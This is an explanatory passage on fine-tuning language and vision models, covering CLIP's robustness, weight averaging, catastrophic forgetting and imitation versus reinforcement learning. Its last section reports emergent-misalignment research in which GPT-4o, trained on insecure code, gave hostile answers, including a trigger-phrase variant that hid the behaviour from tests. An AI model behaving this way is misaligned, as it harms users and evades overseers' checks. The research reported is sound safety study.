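CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to achieve substantial effective robustness on several natural shifts at once. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million images with captions from the web. Training makes the features of an image similar to those of its caption and unlike those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a lemon" and chooses the closest match. It can do this zero-shot, without any fine-tuning on the categories.

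*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts, such as sketches, artworks and unusual backgrounds, by up to 75%. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that on other kinds of shift, CLIP was generally no more robust than the corresponding ImageNet models. CLIP read only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset correctly, fewer than a simple classifier that works on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no images similar to MNIST digits in CLIP's pretraining data.

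CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause of its robustness was unclear. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, the variety of its images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the loss function.

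To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images with this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with category labels. Both had about the same effective robustness as a standard ImageNet model, so captions alone did not improve robustness. In a second experiment, they used a more varied collection of 15 million images and learned the features without any text. They then searched the captions for category names to use as labels. This method used no language model, yet it matched the performance of CLIP-style training. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size as the explanation for differences in effective robustness, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

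Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on varied web images that nobody has sorted into categories. The models in the first experiment were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but later evidence supports their conclusion. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found high robustness in CLIP models pretrained on several different web collections, and none in those pretrained on ImageNet photographs with captions.

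### What fine-tuning did to CLIP

Radford and colleagues then trained a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the close copy of ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on artworks and other renditions and by 2.8 points on sketches. CLIP's effective robustness decreased as they trained on more ImageNet examples.

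Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, also tried full fine-tuning, with a larger loss:

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers trained | 86.2% | 68.6% |

Effective robustness fell by more than these shifted accuracies did, because higher accuracy on ImageNet also raises the expected accuracy on the other datasets. *Interpreting CLIP* found that fine-tuned CLIP models were still clearly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

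A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on ordinary data may not notice that it has become less accurate on shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by up to 8 points on the shifted datasets.

### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the extra loss of accuracy on shifted data from full fine-tuning. Training changes the features along the directions that appear in the training data and leaves other directions unchanged. The head then adjusts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

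A model with three weights is enough to show this. It has two inputs and the output

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The correct answer is x₁ + x₂. For the shoe shop, x₁ might measure how strongly an email supports a refund, and x₂ how strongly a phone photograph does. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the features are already perfect. The new head, v, starts at 0. All the training data are emails, so x₂ is always 0 during training.

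For a training example with x₁ = 1, the loss is ½(vb₁ − 1)², and its gradient has three parts:

- for v: (vb₁ − 1) b₁
- for b₁: (vb₁ − 1) v
- for b₂: 0, because x₂ = 0

Full fine-tuning therefore changes v and b₁ but not b₂. If the steps are very small, v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, 2vb₁(1 − vb₁). Their difference stays at its initial value:

b₁² − v² = 1

Training stops when the answer for emails is right, at vb₁ = 1. Substituting v = 1/b₁ gives b₁⁴ − b₁² − 1 = 0, so b₁² = (1 + √5)/2 = 1.618. This means b₁ = 1.272 and v = 0.786.

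| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Answer when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Answer when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Last-layer training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods are exact on emails. But full fine-tuning changed both the head and the email feature to fit them, and the resulting smaller head underestimates the photographs by 21%. Stopping early would increase this error, because v rises steadily from 0 and never exceeds 0.786.

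Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for networks with two linear layers. If the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the shifted data include directions missing from the training data, last-layer training has a far smaller error on that shifted data than full fine-tuning. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on ordinary data because it can correct them.

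The researchers tested the theory on ten shifts, such as from sketches to photographs and from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe. On average, full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than last-layer training in-distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) but about 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution (59.3% against 66.2%). Three shifts, with losses of 18 to 24 points, account for most of the out-of-distribution gap, and the median loss was 4.5 points. Full fine-tuning did better on the two shifted datasets that closely copied the original data. It also did better on a shift between types of animal when the researchers used a weaker pretrained model, as the theory predicts.

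The direct evidence for distortion is less clear. In one of the animal tests, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. In the simplified theory, features in directions missing from the training data would not move at all.

### Training the last layer first

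The theory suggests a two-stage remedy, which is to train the head alone and then fine-tune all the layers. In the three-weight model, the first stage sets v to 1. The loss is then zero, so the second stage changes nothing, and the answers for photographs stay correct.

In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, two-stage tuning reached 85.7% accuracy on in-distribution data and 68.9% on out-of-distribution data. These figures are about 1 and 10 percentage points higher than those for full fine-tuning from a random head. In the animal test, two-stage tuning moved the features only about a twentieth as far as full fine-tuning did.

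But a good initial head does not always prevent the loss. Wortsman and colleagues started full fine-tuning with the head that CLIP builds from ImageNet's category names. This head was already 76.6% accurate on ImageNet, yet fine-tuning still lowered average accuracy on the shifted datasets by almost 5 points. A mismatch between a new head and old features therefore can't be the whole explanation. Radford and colleagues had suggested that a model might learn patterns that help only on ImageNet, but they did not claim to know whether this was the cause.

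### Averaging old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a remedy that works after fine-tuning has finished. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of each weight before and after:

θ = (1 − m) θ_old + m θ_new

With m = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes 0.50. Averaging produces a single model of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run. For CLIP, equal averaging gave 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted datasets. The averaged model was 8.3 points better on shifted data than the fully fine-tuned model, and better than the original CLIP on both measures. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, averaging raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on shifted data by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered its accuracy on ordinary data by at most 0.3 points.

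If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their outputs. The two models make different mistakes. In the experiments, the original tended to be more confident on shifted data and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the model better suited to the data usually had more influence on the average.

It is less obvious why averaging works for a whole network. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts normally produces a network that does no better than guessing. Fine-tuning appears to keep the weights in a region where weights between the old and new ones also perform well, but Wortsman and colleagues do not establish why.

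Averaging also helps only if the original model contributes something useful. In the three-weight example, the original model's untrained head makes every answer zero. Averaging that model with the fully fine-tuned one gives v = 0.393 and b₁ = 1.136, and the answers fall to 0.45 for emails and 0.39 for photographs.

### Images and robots in 2025 and 2026

*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that plain fine-tuning of CLIP-type image classifiers still severely reduces their accuracy on shifted data and on categories outside the fine-tuning task. It proposes a remedy designed to preserve the geometric relations among the pretrained features.

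Fine-tuning against one kind of shift can also weaken a model against another. Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model on images with small, deliberate changes that cause mistakes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, a 2026 audit, found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests of natural variation. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) traces much of the problem to the deeper layers. The researchers gradually replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP with those of a model adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. Replacing the middle and deep layers reduced accuracy on flowers, food and cars, for both normal and altered images. They recommend changing only the early layers, and changing those as little as possible.

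Robot control shows a similar pattern. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked with models that convert camera images and instructions into movements. In simulation, they took a model pretrained on 117 tasks and fine-tuned it on new tasks, using about 45 demonstrations of each. It learned the new task in familiar scenes but did much worse when they moved the objects, added distractions or changed the background. With too much training, it began to do worse even in familiar scenes, and it also lost ability on earlier tasks.

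Averaging the old and new weights also helped on real robot arms, which had to wipe a whiteboard and put plates in a rack. Their success rate in unfamiliar situations was about 40% higher than with the best earlier fine-tuning method. The researchers chose m by testing on one unfamiliar scene and then measured the results on others. A developer would also need some shifted data to choose m well.

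### When fine-tuning improves shifted accuracy

Visual question answering gives the opposite result. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune PaliGemma-3B, an open Google model that answers questions about images, on 443,752 questions. They then tested the model on nine shifted datasets. Six differ moderately from the training data, for example through rephrased questions or edited photographs. The other three use images and questions from different sources.

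| Method | Ordinary test | Six moderate shifts | Three large shifts | All nine shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4% | 45.7% | 20.1% | 37.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.3% | 75.1% | 37.8% | 62.6% |
| Last layer first, then all | 86.0% | 73.4% | 31.2% | 59.3% |
| Averaged weights | 71.4% | 63.3% | 33.9% | 53.5% |

Plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on every shifted dataset, and the two classic remedies reduced the gain. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) found the same benefit from full fine-tuning of PaliGemma, and that averaging did harm. The gain is in relative robustness. The gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy widened from 17 to 24 points, and effective robustness can't be calculated from these figures without a baseline from comparable models.

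Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning worked well because it kept the model's structure and the loss function from pretraining. Fine-tuning CLIP as a classifier, by contrast, usually removes the text encoder and changes the loss. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), keeping CLIP's original type of loss during adversarial fine-tuning improved robustness across datasets and shifts, which supports this idea. But when Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BASIC-L, a model similar to CLIP, with its pretraining type of loss, averaging the new weights with the old ones still added more than 7 points on shifted data, so keeping the loss had evidently not preserved all of the model's robustness.

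A model's accuracy before fine-tuning probably matters too. PaliGemma started at only 37% on the shifted questions and had much to learn, perhaps including the expected form of the answers, while CLIP started at 73% on its shifted images. A poor start can also make the old weights less useful in an average, although averaging improved results on satellite and wildlife images where the original CLIP had scored below 30%. The amount and variety of fine-tuning data may explain part of the difference between the question-answering model and the robots, which learned from a few dozen demonstrations in one setting.

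Even for PaliGemma, limiting how much the weights changed helped with large shifts. The FTP method keeps each layer's weights within a distance γ of their pretrained values. If a layer has moved by 4 and γ is 2, the method halves the change. FTP reduced accuracy on the ordinary test from 86.3% to 81.8%, but gave the best results on all three of the most distant datasets. On questions about text in photographs, its accuracy was 49.1%, compared with 42.1% for plain fine-tuning.

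### Language models

A language model that answers in text does not need a new, randomly initialized head, because its existing output layer already predicts words. The mechanism in the three-weight example therefore applies less directly. There is also less evidence about these models' accuracy on shifted data, and many tests compare versions of LoRA rather than a model before and after fine-tuning.

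These comparisons suggest that restraining fine-tuning brings modest gains. *CTR-LoRA* (2025) limits the size of LoRA's updates and reports gains of 1.2 to 1.5 points over another LoRA variant on two benchmarks that it treats as out-of-distribution. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) trains the adapter to represent uncertainty about its own weights. It had the best accuracy on five of six shifted question sets, which ranged from school science to law and health. In three of the four subjects furthest from the training data, its stated confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than the other methods' did. A method that estimated uncertainty only after training did best on questions close to the training data.

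Weight averaging has also been applied to mathematical reasoning. As a language model is trained on more worked solutions, its first answer improves but its attempts become less varied. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages weights from early and late in fine-tuning to combine the variety of the earlier model with the accuracy of the later one. On a set of competition problems, the averaged model was more likely to find a correct answer within several attempts. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

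A comparison from October 2026 suggests that the form of the training answers can matter more than the number of weights that change. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) fine-tuned models to recognise unsafe prompts and tested them on prompts from other sources. One of these was WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests. The scores for a text-generating model, averaged over repeated runs, were:

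| What the model learned to produce | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A label from a new classification head | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| A verdict in words | 55.7 | 57.7 |
| A verdict and a reason | 69.0 | 68.7 |

Having the model state its verdict in words instead of using a new head made little difference, which suggests that a mismatched head was not the main problem. Adding a reason to the verdict raised the score by 11 to 13 points, far more than the variation between runs. LoRA and full fine-tuning scored within about 2 points of each other. The choice of which weights to train mattered more in an encoder, a type of model that classifies text without generating any. Full fine-tuning of the encoder scored 69.6 and LoRA scored 63.8, so training fewer weights did not make it more robust.

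## What fine-tuning erases and what it changes by accident

Fine-tuning a model for one task can change how it performs on tasks that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The shoe shop's model might also translate messages and write product descriptions, and training it on refund decisions could make it worse at both. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. It affects unrelated abilities, not just accuracy on shifted versions of the trained task. Fine-tuning can also produce new behaviour that none of the training examples showed.

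### Why an update for one task affects others

Different tasks use many of the same weights. When fine-tuning takes a small gradient step for a new task, the loss on an old task changes by approximately

change in L_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The dot stands for the dot product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are (2, 1) for refunds and (−1, 0.5) for translation. Their dot product is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on refunds lowers the refund loss by about 0.5 and raises the translation loss by about 0.15. The training data contain no translations, so the training loss does not penalize this increase.

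Freezing the shared weights may reduce forgetting. In *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) analyse a linear model in which all tasks share some weights and each task also has its own. In this model, training only the task-specific weights can cause less forgetting than training all of them when successive tasks need similar weights. But training fewer weights does not always reduce forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and still forgot more.

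Another remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. The share of old behaviour that best fits the training data equals the share of old examples in them, so it is zero without replay and a tenth if a tenth of the examples are old. Developers often lack the original training data, but *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that text generated by the model before fine-tuning can take their place. Adding such text eliminated forgetting in one of its experiments.

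### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Imitation and reinforcement learning use different training answers. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, the answers y come from a teacher, which may be a person or another model:

L_imitation(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | x)], with y from the teacher

E is the average over the training questions x and their answers. In reinforcement learning, the answers come from the model itself:

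L_RL(θ) = −E[A(x, y) log p_θ(y | x)], with y from p_θ

A is the advantage, which is positive for answers that score better than the model's other answers to the same question and negative for those that score worse. Minimising the loss makes the better answers more likely. The gradient is taken only through the logarithm, and the sampled answers are held fixed. Training is called on-policy when it uses the model's own current outputs and off-policy when it uses answers from elsewhere.

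In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open language model. They fine-tuned it separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o supplied the worked answers for imitation in mathematics and chemistry. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on success or failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks that included common sense, general knowledge and programming. A fourth experiment trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

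The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new and old performance each method achieved. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities, and their scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly constant as they learned. With imitation, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp loss on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, models trained by imitation kept some earlier abilities at modest new-task accuracy, but lost them quickly as that accuracy rose. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off for imitation in chemistry.

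### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than are practical with language models to find out what determined the amount of forgetting. They therefore trained a small network to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. The network chose from ten digit labels, and any even label was correct for an even digit. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One set of training labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used either 0 or 4 for even digits and either 1 or 5 for odd ones. They did about 500 runs with each method, counting copies saved partway through training.

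The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model p_0 and the fine-tuned model p_θ, averaged over inputs from the new task:

E[KL(p_0(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))], with x from the new task

Results from both training methods and both teachers fell on a single curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, a curve of the same type explained 71%. The result is surprising because the measure uses no data from the forgotten tasks. A developer can also calculate the measure during fine-tuning.

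Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the small network. Changes in the weights had R² values of 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the activations had values of 0.52 to 0.55. KL divergence in the opposite direction reached 0.93, so the evidence for preferring one direction is weak. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that imitation changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does in every layer, and proposed that these changes overwrite earlier learning. The results from the small network suggest that the size of the weight change is at best a rough guide to forgetting.

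A further test separated the effect of KL divergence from that of the training method. For each digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct set of label probabilities closest to the original model's, then trained the network to imitate labels drawn from them. This network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. A network trained to imitate one that had already gone through reinforcement learning showed about the same balance of learning and forgetting as its teacher. In this setting, that balance depended on which answers the network ended up giving, and little on the method that produced them. The test has no direct equivalent for open-ended language tasks, because nobody can calculate the closest correct answers exactly.

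### Why a model's own outputs keep it close

Suppose the shop's model receives a message that deserves a refund. "Yes" and "Approved" are both correct, and "No" is wrong.

| | "Yes" | "Approved" | "No" | KL(new ‖ original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Closest correct model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Copy of a teacher who always writes "Approved" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.90 |

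Both new models are always right, but the teacher's copy is much further from the original. The closest correct model keeps the original three-to-one ratio between the two correct answers. Sampling many answers from the original model and discarding every "No" gives the same distribution.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward repeats this kind of filtering and ends at the closest correct model. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet those conditions. Their theorem uses the KL divergence in the table, but their predictor of forgetting uses the opposite direction, in which a probability of exactly zero makes the divergence infinite. If every zero in the table becomes 0.01 and the other probabilities shrink to make room, the divergences are 1.18 and 2.91, so the ranking stays the same.

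A short calculation shows another reason for the stability of on-policy training. If a model imitates fresh samples of its own answers without any filtering, the average gradient is zero:

Σ_y p_θ(y | x) ∇log p_θ(y | x) = Σ_y ∇p_θ(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

Once all the model's answers are correct, filtering removes none of them, and further training on them doesn't change the model on average. Training on answers from a teacher with a fixed preference for "Approved" would keep shifting the model towards that word. Training on the model's own saved answers can also keep changing it, because they no longer represent what the current model would write.

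This may explain a result from Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) in *Retaining by Doing*. Models trained on correct answers they had written before fine-tuning still forgot a great deal. When the models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing, and they were at least as accurate on the new task as with a separate teacher. Generating new answers once per pass also takes much less compute than doing so at every step.

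### The dispute over the cause

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary imitation in two respects. It uses the model's own answers, and it usually pushes down the wrong ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Model's own answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | Imitation |

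GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning method in these studies, scores several answers to the same question against each other. SimPO trains a model to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones, and here both kinds came from external sources. The two methods in the left column gave similar results, and both caused less forgetting and smaller KL divergences than the two on the right. Learning from wrong answers was therefore not the main cause of the difference.

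Chen and colleagues also conclude that on-policy data are the main cause. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. The table gives the gain on the trained task and then the average drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop means a slight improvement.

| Model and trained task | Imitation | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
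| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

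REINFORCE is an older method that does not compare answers with each other. Models trained with it forgot almost as little as those trained with GRPO, which suggests that GRPO's stability does not come from how it calculates the advantage. In several cases, however, the REINFORCE models also learned much less, which could explain why they forgot so little. Qwen's results on the arithmetic puzzles are a better comparison, because REINFORCE produced slightly larger gains than imitation there and caused no forgetting.

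The rival explanation comes from Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which answers questions about images, on seven tasks in succession. After imitation, its accuracy on the first task, a set of science questions, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. On a general benchmark, imitation lowered its score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2%. The June 2026 version of the paper attributes the difference to selective updates. The advantage in GRPO is

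A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is the reward for answer i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same question. If two of eight answers are correct, A is 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the others. If all eight are wrong, every r_i equals r̄ and the question causes no update. Imitation would still force the model to copy an answer it had no way of finding.

The experiment with four methods does not rule this out, because 1–0 Reinforce also ignores any question that the model always gets wrong. The results with saved answers are stronger evidence against it, because those training sets also left out every question the models had failed to answer, yet the models forgot severely. Selective updates may help, but they do not seem to be enough without fresh answers.

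All three groups agree that an explicit penalty on KL divergence is not the main cause. Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simplified simulation by Chen and colleagues, a probability curve had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the new-task peak to its target and left the old-knowledge peak almost intact. When the target was further away, it also damaged the old-knowledge peak. When the curve started with only one peak, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than imitation did.

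### How well the KL law holds elsewhere

Chen and colleagues tested the KL law on their own models and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. A straight line would therefore explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the curve in the earlier language model experiments. The law correctly predicted that GRPO would forget less than imitation, but it was less successful at ranking the two forms of imitation. On the arithmetic puzzles, the smallest Llama model had a divergence of 797 after training on its own saved answers and 1,255 after training on a teacher's, but forgetting was almost equal, with drops of 25.3 and 24.2 points.

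The law fits even less well across tasks. The smallest Qwen model lost 14 points after training on general knowledge with a divergence of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on the puzzles with a divergence of 34.9. Divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, so combining them could make the law look weaker than it is for any single task. Each estimate also used only 100 examples.

Other results on this law are mixed. *GFT* (2026) supports it. With a small mathematical model, imitation produced the largest divergence and severe forgetting, while GRPO stayed close to the original. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset, but on another, larger divergences often went with less forgetting. Each correlation rests on only six data points. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic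 Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting increased with divergence when training used a method that makes random changes to the weights and keeps what works. It found no such relation for GRPO, which stayed much closer to the original model.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They found that reinforcement learning retained more than imitation despite a larger KL divergence. They looked for the attention heads that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model needed for chemistry questions. About 68% of the original heads were still in use after reinforcement learning, and 52% after imitation. They propose that preserving these internal mechanisms matters more than preserving the output probabilities.

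However, this is not a clean test of the law. They measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas the law concerns divergence on the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the model already trained by imitation, so the comparison is between imitation alone and imitation followed by reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning restored some of the original heads, part of what imitation disrupted was recoverable.

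The KL law is therefore useful for comparing training runs on one task, but not reliable enough to predict forgetting across tasks and models. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a large shift on the new task disrupts earlier knowledge, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

### Gentler imitation

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) provide the strongest counterexample to the view that imitation inevitably causes forgetting, in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They point out that developers usually choose training settings by performance on the new task alone. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, the settings that scored best on that task caused catastrophic forgetting. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities.

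They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had found that imitation caused the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge. With different settings, imitation matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. In another test, a model learned chemistry and then tool use. Changing only the settings for the second stage allowed it to retain what it had learned about chemistry.

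Joshi and colleagues compared imitation with self-distillation, an on-policy method. A copy of the model gets a worked example in its prompt and guides the version in training, which writes its own answers without the example. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings, but it too could cause severe forgetting when they chose settings only for new-task performance. When they chose settings for both learning and retention, imitation was competitive with self-distillation.

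These results weaken some of the earlier comparisons. Lai and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate ten times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. The comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues is less affected, because they tried five learning rates for imitation on language models and compared the best results, although they did not try any below 0.00001. The results also don't contradict the KL law, under which imitation can retain as much as reinforcement learning if it stays equally close to the original model.

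A low learning rate can prevent severe forgetting but also keep a model from learning the new task. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), this happened at the lowest of three rates when a model was trained to label parts of speech. Chen and colleagues had a similar result when they trained models on the models' own saved answers, even after more passes through the data.

How much a model forgets also depends on its teacher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google. The Gemma model forgot much more, probably because the demonstrations were less like its own answers. The smaller Qwen model even did better than the reinforcement learning models on one set of difficult science questions. Many developers still see large losses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting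 in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 percentage points in general capabilities after training by imitation.

### When style changes the answer

Correct training examples can cause errors through their wording alone. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* for a simple classifier that has several possible outputs for each answer.

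The shop's model might choose whichever of four replies scores highest. For a phone message that does not qualify for a refund, "No" and "Declined" score 1.0 each, and "Yes" and "Approved" score 0.9 each, so the model correctly refuses. The shop then fine-tunes it on other phone messages. The teacher is always right but strongly prefers "Approved" to "Yes", and has no preference between the refusals. For phone messages, training raises the score of "Approved" by 0.3 and lowers that of "Yes" by the same amount. The two approvals still average 0.9, but "Approved" now scores 1.2, so the model grants a refund it should refuse.

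Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in the theory because it rewards both approvals equally. If the model starts without a preference between them, it never develops one. The proof also assumes that the original classifier is perfect, that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other, and that imitation continues only for a limited time. A real language model already prefers some wordings, so reinforcement learning might strengthen those preferences. The theory shows that matching a teacher's style can be harmful by itself, but not how much of the forgetting in large models this effect explains.

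Changes in style may account for some very large drops in performance. Chen and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with GPT-4's. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of the comparisons. After learning arithmetic puzzles by imitation, it won none. Two passes through 10,000 puzzles probably didn't remove everything the model knew about conversation. The model may instead have learned to treat every request like a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt recovered abilities that had seemed lost.

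### Broad effects of insecure code

Further fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so Chen and colleagues included safety tests among their measures of forgetting. Separately, narrow training can create harmful behaviour in areas the training data did not cover.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, while the original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

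In control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself. It also differed from ordinary loss of safety training. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests rarely gave hostile answers to the open questions, while the model trained on insecure code still refused many harmful requests. When the training data contained insecure code only after a trigger phrase, the model gave hostile answers only after that phrase, so tests without it would have missed the problem.

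The journal version, published in Nature in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports rates as high as 50% with the newer model GPT-4.1.

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. Pretraining text includes malicious speakers as well as helpful ones, and a model has to represent both to predict what they will write. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activations associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it in a fine-tuned model reduced such answers. Training the fine-tuned model on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour.

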